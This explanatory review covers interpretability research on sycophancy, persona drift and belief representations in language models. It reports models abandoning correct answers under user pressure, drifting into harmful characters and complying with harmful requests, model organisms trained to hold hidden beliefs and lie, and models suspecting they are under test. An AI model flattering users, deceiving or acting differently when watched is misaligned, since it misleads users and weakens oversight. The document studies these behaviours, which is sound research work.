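Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, still labelled by whether the answers were true. The new classifier had to score true answers higher whether the assistant was expected to give them or their opposites. They used this classifier for their main experiments on factual questions but did not do the same for ethics, the part closest to values, so the ethical reversal may reflect only which reply was expected.

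### What changed in Gemma

The main experiments used two transcripts. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the assistant explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The researchers inserted each transcript into Gemma's context as if Gemma had written it, then tested the model on both generic questions and questions related to the conversation.

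The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. For questions related to the conversation, it became negative in both cases, so the classifier now scored false answers as more factual than true ones. Gemma's accuracy changed along with the margin.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness transcript | After the chakra transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
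| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

Confusion alone would lower accuracy on balanced questions to about 50%, so a score of 0% means that Gemma systematically gave the wrong answer. Accuracy also dropped on identity questions. A character who claims to be a god might well give odd answers about being a language model, so this drop fits the idea that the transcript changed which character was speaking as well as its views on chakras.

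The percentages are consistent with sets of only 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras, so the exact figures don't mean much. The "correct" answers about consciousness also assume that the model has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The researchers included chakras partly to have a less ambiguous case.

Answers related to the conversation were already reversed by about layer 24 to 26, where the classifier could first reliably read factuality, and they mostly stayed reversed through the later layers. The classifier therefore found no stage at which Gemma represented the original answer as true before reversing it.

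Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long conversation, so it is hard to attribute the difference to size itself. Still, these results give no reason to expect bigger models to be more stable.

### A changed view or a different part?

One reading of these results is that the conversation changed the model's internal representation as well as its words. The other is that the representation follows the role the model is playing, and no lasting belief has changed. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards the second reading.

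The main experiments support the first reading. The classifier had learned to ignore at least one kind of instructed reversal, and the change appeared in many layers. The change affected the subject of the conversation but had little effect on general facts. A model that had only learned to say the opposite of the truth would also have reversed its answers about sound.

The best evidence for the second reading comes from a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's margin swung back and forth as the speakers alternated. Someone persuaded by an argument doesn't usually change their mind every time the other person talks, so the representation seems to reflect the current speaker's position.

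But a character can also change its mind. If the one adviser in the owner's chat came to represent monitoring differently and kept doing so, that would fit both readings. They differ only on whether anything beneath the character has changed too.

The other experiments separate the readings less well than they seem to:

- **Replayed transcripts.** The researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as possible, and found similar reversals. They take the similarity as a sign of role play. However, a model processes a given transcript in the same way whoever wrote it, so the only difference could have come from the wording. What the result does show is that Gemma didn't need to come up with the claims itself.
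- **Explicit fiction.** When the assistant's earlier reply was a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name had a larger effect, but a much smaller one than the conversations. So a claim's presence in the context isn't enough to reverse the representation. Both readings predict this, since novelists don't come to believe their plots either.
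- **Self-criticism.** At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user said that the model had been under evaluation and asked it to review its answers. The scripted reply criticised them. The margin moved substantially back towards the truth but remained below zero. Such a quick recovery fits a change of part, but a sincere convert might also respond to criticism. The margin for generic questions fell as well, unexpectedly, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

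The study also can't show that these representations produce Gemma's answers, because the researchers read them after the answer was in the text. Their tests of steering and of a probe trained without labels gave further reasons not to assume that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation. Neither of the two main transcripts closely resembles the owner's chat. Both involve role play or an attempt to get around the model's training, whereas the owner argues against a position that the model first defends.

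### How a user's opinion displaces a known answer

The change is easier to follow from layer to layer when the pressure is simpler. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, each with about 7 billion weights, multiple-choice exam questions and added one sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong, but the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

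The researchers used a technique called the *logit lens*. A model normally turns the activations from its last layer into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. Wang and colleagues converted the scores for the four options into a *decision score*:

DS(x) = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

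The option that is ahead at a given layer gets 1 and the one in last place gets 0. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. Runs in which the user stated an opinion diverged from runs without one between layers 16 and 19. The right answer pulled ahead in the runs without an opinion, but the user's answer pulled ahead in the others and became dominant at around layer 19. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar shift near layer 22.

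Wang and colleagues found that the right answer never gained a strong lead when the user had stated an opinion. The opinion seems to prevent the model from settling on the right answer, rather than causing it to work out that answer and then replace it with the one the user wants. However, the decision score is a crude measure of strength, because it stretches even a tiny gap between the options to fill the whole range from 0 to 1.

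The researchers tested causation with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another. Copying from the run without an opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. But they patched Llama at layer 32, its last, and Qwen at layer 27, which is also at or near the end. Another passage puts the peak difference for Llama at layer 23. Patching that late comes close to swapping the answers themselves, so the results give little evidence of where the opinion had its effect.

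Models also agreed more with opinions introduced by "I believe" than by "they believe", by 13.6% on average, while a user's claim to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. The content was the same in each case, so part of the effect must come from deference to the person in the conversation.

### Is the original answer still recoverable?

The logit lens can miss an answer that the model represents in a form not yet ready for output. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signals in Llama 3.1 8B. They used only questions that the model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user named a wrong option. As a control, they stated no opinion and instead swapped the letters of two options, which changes the letter the model should choose.

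Patching activations from the plain run into the control, one layer at a time, had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. In the runs with a user's opinion, the same patching began to restore the original answer around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the end of the prompt several layers before the model picks an answer, and it biases the choice.

A small set of *attention heads*, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, carries the opinion. Switching off a few of them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely reduced its accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads carried the opinion.

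Removing the opinion from inside the model recovers the original answer in one sense, but it is a lot like removing the opinion from the prompt. It shows that the model would have answered correctly without the opinion, which the plain run had already established. A claim of surface compliance would need evidence that the original answer is present in the model *while* it gives the other one.

Chen and colleagues' results depend on the kind of pressure. When the user named a wrong answer, the heads that retrieve answers encoded the wrong one, and the heads carrying the opinion didn't strongly encode the right one. When the user only said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads was involved, and several of them strongly encoded the original answer. The researchers think these heads suppress it. If so, a model that changes its answer when the user only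 expresses doubt still represents the original answer, while a model given a specific alternative may not. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also studied models that dropped a correct answer after a user disagreed, and found that the relevant heads attend to the disagreement itself.

Longer persuasive passages work in a similar way. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that a few attention heads in the middle layers copy whichever option they attend to, and that persuasive text redirects their attention. In Llama 3, restoring only the main head's attention pattern raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring its full output. Successful persuasion appeared as a jump from one option to another rather than a gradual loss of confidence.

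Sun and colleagues also trained probes that could distinguish the true option from the promoted one using the model's activations. This doesn't establish that the model still represents which option is true, because the passage argued for only one of the two, and the probes may only have detected which one it promoted.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the strongest claim that a model's original judgement survives when it gives in to a user. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, many of the attention heads that distinguish true statements from false ones also respond when a user states a false belief. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but hardly changed its accuracy at judging statements (69% to 70%). After Meta updated the post-training of its 70-billion-weight Llama model, sycophancy fell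 from 39% to 3.5%, but most of the same heads still responded to both false statements and users' false beliefs.

Pandey concludes that the models notice the user's error and agree anyway. The evidence clearly shows that they can register an error and that doing so helps them resist. It is less clear that they register it when they give in. The signal comes from comparing prompts with wrong opinions to prompts with right ones, and Gemma 2 2B resisted most of the wrong ones. A comparison limited to the cases where it gave in would be a better test.

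Reasoning models provide different evidence because they write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined such models under sustained pressure. In one class of failures, the correct option was still the most probable in 84% of cases between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. That looks more like surface compliance than anything in the multiple-choice studies of smaller models, though the finding is based on the model's output probabilities rather than its internal representations.

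### From facts to opinions

To answer the owner's question, an experimenter would have to look for the model's original stance instead of a correct answer, but models may give way on opinions differently than on facts. Pandey found that agreement with opinions used many of the same attention heads as agreement with factual errors, but their outputs pointed in nearly perpendicular directions in the two cases. Switching off these heads had only small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions.

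In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested the difference with conversations in which a user pushed back against the model's first reply. They trained a probe to detect whether the model had given way on a fact, then used it on conversations about opinions. The figures below are the probability that a probe ranks a reply in which the model gave way above one in which it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

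| Model | Probe trained and tested on opinions | Probe trained on facts, tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The two kinds of giving way look almost the same internally in Gemma but are largely distinct in Llama. Wang and Chen both did their layer-by-layer work mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, so their results are an especially uncertain guide to what happens when that model gives way on a question of values. Even the opinion conversations were a mild version of the owner's case, because the model started out neutral and didn't have to abandon a view of its own.

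### How far the model has moved from the Assistant

The studies so far track one answer at a time. *The Assistant Axis* instead measures whether the model is still in its usual character, since a change of character may cause the model to reverse its answer.

To find the axis, the researchers prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. A separate model checked whether the responses were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations for those that were. They also averaged the activations for the model's default behaviour. The axis is the default average minus the average of the roles the model had fully adopted.

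They chose this direction not only for convenience but also because the main direction along which the roles differed from one another was very similar to it in all three models. Roles like consultant were at one end and fantastical characters at the other, with the default Assistant close to the consultant end. But other directions may also separate the Assistant from its roles, and *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a direction of this kind only as a measuring scale.

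The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that asked for a bounded task or practical instructions kept a model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away.

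A numerical summary of the meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position.

If so, a request for a dinner plan in the owner's chat should bring the model back to its usual character, because it is a practical task, even though the argument is still in the context. Any part of the concession that depended on drift might then disappear. But this inference is uncertain, because some of the latest message's predictive power may come from the earlier turns. Messages in a therapy conversation resemble one another and differ from messages about code, so the latest message also indicates what kind of conversation it belongs to.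 A better test would put the same message at the end of many different conversations.

In one case study, researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. They then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and its internal representations drifted back into the Assistant's range. When they next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the attempts, even though the original instruction was still in the transcript.

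Short conversations may make models look more stable than they are. *ContextEcho* (2026), a behavioural study of 23 frontier models, found that some drifted substantially during long coding sessions, although a single reminder largely restored their usual manner. *The Assistant Axis* found little drift in coding, but it used short conversations and only models smaller than the frontier models of the time.

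Distance from the Assistant also doesn't reveal a model's values. Models that had moved further away in one reply were more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, even though the demon was much more likely to help with something harmful. The owner's model could also change its view of monitoring without moving along the axis.

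### Holding the model in place

If drift helps to cause a change in behaviour, preventing the drift should prevent the change. The researchers did this by *activation capping*, which replaces the activations h at a layer with

h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula leaves a position of 7 unchanged and raises a position of 2 to 5 by adding 3v. They set τ near the average position of the default Assistant and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

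When prompts assigned the model a harmful character, capping its position along the axis reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The position therefore affects the model's behaviour and isn't just a by-product of what it says.

The most relevant case for conversational pressure involved a user who insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user kept pushing, its activations moved away from the Assistant and it began endorsing the user's theories, even after the user said that family members were worried. When the researchers sent the same messages with the activation cap on, Qwen kept hedging and encouraged healthier behaviour. This is a single conversation, and the two versions differ in more than activations, because the capped version also had Qwen's more cautious early replies in its context.

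An experimenter could run the owner's whole argument with and without the cap. If the model concedes in both versions, it has changed its answer while remaining close to its usual character. If it concedes only without the cap, drift probably contributed. Capping might also make the model more stubborn in general, so the experimenter should include a conversation in which the user corrects a real mistake. If the capped model rejects the correction, the cap is blocking good reasons along with pressure.

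## Can a probe tell a held belief from a played part?

A probe turns a model's activations into a score, but researchers have to work out what the score measures. If the owner's argument raises the score for "secret monitoring is acceptable", the model may have accepted the claim, or the probe may be detecting what an adviser would say at this point in the conversation. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need a standard for when an internal direction counts as a belief.

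Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for judging whether a representation inside a model counts as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The usual ways of finding out what people believe depend on incentives. For example, someone who can choose to win a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true will bet on whichever seems more likely. A model can't collect the money, so Herrmann and Levinstein look inside it for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output.

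| Standard | Requirement | Test on the stance about monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Scores match the truth on questions the model should know | Ordinary facts still score correctly after the argument |
| Coherence | Scores respect logic and don't depend on wording | "Secret monitoring is acceptable" and "secret monitoring is wrong" get opposite scores |
| Uniformity | The same formula works across subjects | A probe fitted to other subjects also works on monitoring |
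| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Altering the representation changes the staff handbook |

### Many properties coincide with truth

Accuracy is hard to test on a claim like "secret monitoring is acceptable." Researchers can only check a probe against settled answers, so Herrmann and Levinstein leave out most claims in philosophy and economics, and this one would have to be left out too. An experimenter would have to fit the probe to factual claims and rely on uniformity for it to work on values. The evidence for uniformity is weak even among factual claims. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth seemed to differ between plain and negated statements about cities.

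Settled facts cause a further problem because many other properties coincide with truth in statements about them. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier team's small neural network probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B. When they trained the probes on some subjects and tested them on another, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. When they added "not" to statements of scientific fact, accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Training on every original dataset and on negated statements about companies raised it only to 53–60%.

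Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that such a probe might be tracking instead of truth, including "Sentence is true and socially acceptable to assert" and "Sentence is believed by person X". The second is the main worry about the owner's model. As opposite day showed, a probe fitted in an empty context can't distinguish what is true from what the speaker would assert. An argument can also make the two differ, and that is when an experimenter needs the probe most.

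A truth probe might also be measuring how likely a statement is as text. True statements are often more probable than false ones, and after five messages in favour of monitoring, approval has become a probable continuation. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes may track likelihood or coherence rather than belief. They found that a separate probe for what a historical character would endorse was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe, so the two probes had not found the same direction. But nearly perpendicular directions are common in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a truth probe could still respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds.

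The format of the text can also affect a probe's scores. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements and used it on chats, so they checked whether it still ranked true statements above false ones in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B it did so at deeper layers, but at shallow layers it was no better than chance. The baseline also shifted between formats, so they compared differences between scores instead of interpreting single scores. For the same reason, a positive score for monitoring would mean little without scores for other claims in the same conversation.

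### A probe trained without labels

If labels are the source of the trouble, an obvious remedy is to do without them. *Contrast-consistent search*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, the probe gives probabilities p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), and training minimises

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

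The first term penalises pairs of scores that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a total penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the scores towards the extremes however confident the model is. The method can therefore show at best which side a model favours, not how strongly.

Burns and colleagues often reached accuracies above 80% with their method. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, the probes met the mathematical goal almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate. The probe had mostly learned to spot the word "not", since its average score at the last layer was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one.

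A better version could avoid that mistake and still fail to distinguish a belief from a played part. A speaker who always takes a side affirms either a claim or its negation, never both, so "what this speaker would assert" satisfies the formula as well as truth does. If the adviser is consistent, testing for coherence therefore can't distinguish the adviser's script from the model's view, however many logical combinations the experimenter adds.

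Lampinen and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on Gemma 3 27B. They fitted the probe 100 times and kept the 70 versions that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly without a conversation. After a long conversation, these versions often did worse than chance even on general questions that were not in dispute. Gemma itself still answered nearly all of those questions correctly, so the fault lay in the probe. Experimenters can therefore test a probe on ordinary facts after an argument. If it fails, it can't be trusted on the subject of the argument.

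### Did the belief change, or the code?

Passing that check isn't enough, because the labelled classifier from the main experiments by Lampinen's group passed it and its scores on the topic of the conversation still reversed. Gemma may have kept the same internal code and changed what it represented as true, or the code for that topic may have flipped, so that the direction no longer meant "true" there. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity distinguishes these cases, because they count a direction that flips with the subject as a different way of encoding truth.

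Steering can test what a direction means at a given point in a conversation, since pushing activations towards "true" should make the model treat claims as true. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction that predicted, from the activations just before Gemma answered, whether the right answer was "yes". Pushing along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no conversation in the context, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. With questions about consciousness, however, the push had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

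This direction differs from the one used to score finished answers, and it occurs at a different point in the text, so the experiment can't show which explanation of the earlier reversal is right. It does show that experimenters can't assume a push will have the same effect after an argument as it had in a fresh chat. Success in one long conversation also doesn't guarantee success in the next.

*Sparse autoencoders*, which researchers use to look for individual concepts, also rely on the assumption that a direction keeps its meaning. They break activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and Sai Sumedh R., 2025) shows that the mathematics of these tools treats concepts as independent from one moment to the next, with statistics that stay constant. In real text, the number of dimensions a model uses grows as it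 reads, and the relations between concepts depend on context. The paper's alternative method splits each representation into a part that can be predicted from earlier text and a remainder that contains the new information. Applied to the owner's chat, it might separate what the conversation had already established from what the latest message added. But a stance the model had adopted and a part it was playing would both become predictable as the chat went on, so the split alone wouldn't distinguish them.

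### One score, two explanations

The standard of use is the most promising for this purpose. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate its importance with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can make good forecasts by reversing every tip, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to the original tips. A probe can likewise be accurate by reading activations that the model uses for something else.

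Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend intervening on the model's representations. They imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If changing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend the newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief.

Such a push doesn't by itself show whether the model has changed its view or is playing a part. In an invented example, the score for "secret monitoring is acceptable" rises from −3 to 2 after the owner's argument. The experimenter asks the model for its opinion, then repeats the question in another copy of the chat while pushing the score back to −3. In further copies, the experimenter ends the consultation and tells the model to check a different firm's staff policy for problems. The policy includes a clause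 allowing secret monitoring, which nobody points out. Before the argument, the model let such clauses pass 20% of the time.

| Result after the argument | If the view changed | If the model is playing a part |
|---|---|---|
| Score during the consultation | 2 | 2 |
| Approves when the owner asks | 90% | 90% |
| Approves when the owner asks, with the score pushed back | 15% | 15% |
| Lets the clause pass in the new job | 80% | 20% |
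| Lets the clause pass in the new job, with the score pushed back | 20% | 20% |

The score, the stated opinion and the effect of the push on that opinion are the same in both columns. The columns differ only when the consultation ends and the model has to make a choice that it has no reason to base on the adviser's opinion. The push is still needed in the new job to test whether that choice depends on the direction the probe found. If the model let the clause pass 80% of the time with or without the push, its conduct would have changed, but the probe would have measured something other than what changed it.

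The experimenter should also push the activations equally far in a random direction, in case any disturbance makes the model stricter. Because the effect of steering can reverse, the experimenter also needs to test the push in the same conversation, on claims whose effect on behaviour is already known. If the model were playing a character that kept its views through a change of job, this test would still count that as a changed view. On the character account that isn't an error, because only a character's views can change.

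Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also fit together over time. Under the usual Bayesian rule, a reasoner who learns E should adopt its old probabilities conditional on E, or P₁(·) = P₀(· | E). This suggests a further test of the owner's influence. In a fresh chat, an experimenter could ask the model to suppose that all the owner's factual claims were true, then read the score for monitoring. If the score rose much further in the original conversation, the facts alone would not explain the change. The rest could come from the owner's moral arguments, the owner's insistence or the model's own concession, and the experimenter could remove these one at a time.

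### Lie detectors and known beliefs

Researchers can test a probe more directly on models whose beliefs they already know. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a trait worth studying. These were reasoning models with hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Cooney used the models' written reasoning to verify these beliefs and showed that they carried over to tasks outside the training data.

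The study compared four lie detectors: two probes that read activations, a classifier that used the probabilities of the model's words, and a second model that judged the written reasoning. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts gave the models a reason to lie. On the model organisms, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. Only the judge of written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Part of its success came from how the models were selected, because Cooney had verified their beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning.

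A model that lies because its prompt gives it a motive is close to one that is playing a part. A probe that detects prompted lies may therefore be detecting the set-up for lying rather than a conflict with what the model believes. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about models' beliefs. The owner's model is a harder case than the model organisms because nobody has independently established what it believes after the argument.

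### Translating activations into words

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so a researcher doesn't have to choose in advance which property to look for. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The training questions need known answers, such as what a system prompt contained. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that this limits the training data to questions whose answers researchers can establish. If someone asked an oracle whether the owner's model really approved of monitoring, its answer would depend on how well it generalised from questions of a different kind.

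A *natural language autoencoder* needs no such answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written description z. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone, and training reduces the average error

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. The versions in the study recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by first training both copies on summaries of text and then penalising the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point.

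The descriptions can pick up assumptions about the user that the model never states. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message, and the descriptions suggested that the model assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In the owner's chat, a description might mention that the user wants agreement, which a probe for "acceptable" would miss.

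But the descriptions also contain made-up claims. If a text is about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These findings are less useful for judging persuasion, because "An adviser is coming round to the user's view" is the obvious theme of the owner's transcript and could appear throughout the descriptions whether or not the adviser was sincere.

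The researchers also had no known correct answers to check against when they studied whether Claude suspected it was being tested. They instead compared situations that should make the suspicion more or less likely. The descriptions mentioned it more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. An experimenter could similarly compare the descriptions produced after a user gives good reasons for monitoring with those produced after a user merely insists. If the descriptions mentioned pleasing the user more often after insistence, that would be evidence that the tool can detect deference, though not that every such mention is correct.

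Editing a description gives a causal test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed the mentions of habits and carrots to match. They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between the outputs. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. With the owner's model, an experimenter could replace "the adviser accepts monitoring" with "the user wants the adviser to accept monitoring" and see whether the policy check changed. A failed edit would be weak evidence if the method again worked only about half the time.

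Anthropic's interpretability team has other ways of reading activations. One is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) say reads out the concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers. Such tools are needed more now because written reasoning, the evidence that worked best in Cooney's tests, may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Because more of a model's thinking may go unwritten, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

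## How deep is a belief from the prompt compared with one trained into the weights?

Suppose a developer trains a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. The developer knows which belief the training was meant to change, but nobody knows what, if anything, the owner's argument for secret monitoring changed. A researcher can put the 450°F claim in the prompt of a copy without that training and compare how the two models behave.

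*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares prompted beliefs with trained ones by measuring *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pre-training. Belief depth has three parts. *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. *Robustness* is whether the model keeps the claim when someone challenges it or tells the model to examine its beliefs. *Internal representation* is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for genuine knowledge.

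### Three ways to implant a false claim

The researchers used 24 false claims in four groups. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which its training data ends.

| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
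| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

The cake claim is in the egregious group. Like the others, it came with a detailed background story, in which professional bakers also use frozen butter and add vinegar and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant each claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights at a chosen layer so that the model completes a phrase such as "the best temperature for baking cakes" with "450°F" instead of "350°F". Each edit replaces only one short phrase, so they had to split the story behind each claim into many single-sentence edits.

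The third method was *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF). Language models wrote 40,000 documents, such as textbook pages and news articles, that took the claim for granted. The researchers then trained Llama to predict these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to stop it from bringing up baking in unrelated conversations. False beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, whereas the owner's model changed its stated view after five messages.

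### Using the claim

The researchers tested generality with tasks that didn't state the claim but that it should affect. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth.

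With both prompting and SDF, the models applied most of the claims in practical tasks, apart from egregious ones, and used them in reasoning several steps away from the original subject. Mechanistic editing did much worse. By this measure, a good prompt is about as effective as training on thousands of documents, although the rates cover only replies that clearly took one side.

But as with the staff handbook, a prompted model can pass this test without believing anything. It may write 450 into the oven code only because the prompt seems to call for it.

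### Defending the claim

The two methods produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model it had just been trained on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns.

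Prompted models often gave up their false claims, while SDF models mostly kept those outside the egregious group. One claim was that Kansas voters had removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. When told to answer from its own beliefs, the prompted model said voters had rejected the amendment and correctly named it, so it evidently still had access to its original knowledge. The SDF model repeated the false result.

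Longer reasoning didn't help the trained models much either. The researchers used SDF to implant six of the claims in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and made it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one reply about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models changed position during their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

The first test is easier for an SDF model, however. Unlike an SDF model, a prompted model has the false claim in its context, so an instruction to disregard what it was taught can be read as referring to that text. The prompted model's return to 350°F might therefore show obedience to the newer instruction, just as its answer of 450°F might have shown obedience to the older one. The debate is a fairer test because the opponent attacked the claim itself. The prompted model retreated less completely over Kansas in that test.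 It apologised for an account that didn't make sense but never said that the amendment had failed.

Genuine knowledge may not pass every test of robustness either. The researchers also gave models a fictional web search whose results contradicted the implanted claim, and the SDF models' belief in it dropped substantially. But when the results supported the false claim, the unmodified Llama moved towards it to a comparable degree for most kinds of claim. A model can know the right answer from pre-training and still abandon it after reading an authoritative page. The robustness of an implanted belief is therefore best measured against that of the model's true beliefs under the same pressure.

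In that experiment, evidence had the least effect when it was in a system prompt, more when it came from a user, and the most when it came from a web search. Testing even the best of 20 system prompts may therefore underestimate what a model could come to accept from its context.

Another test separated belief from pretence more directly. The researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, then gave it a reason to stop pretending by putting it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did, a difference that ordinary questions had not revealed.

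### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues write that prompted models internally "know" their claims are false, but their standard probes don't show this. They trained the probes on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, then applied them to the true and false answers to questions about each implanted claim. They counted a belief as implanted only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Most prompted claims and most SDF claims met this standard, and the exceptions were mainly egregious claims.

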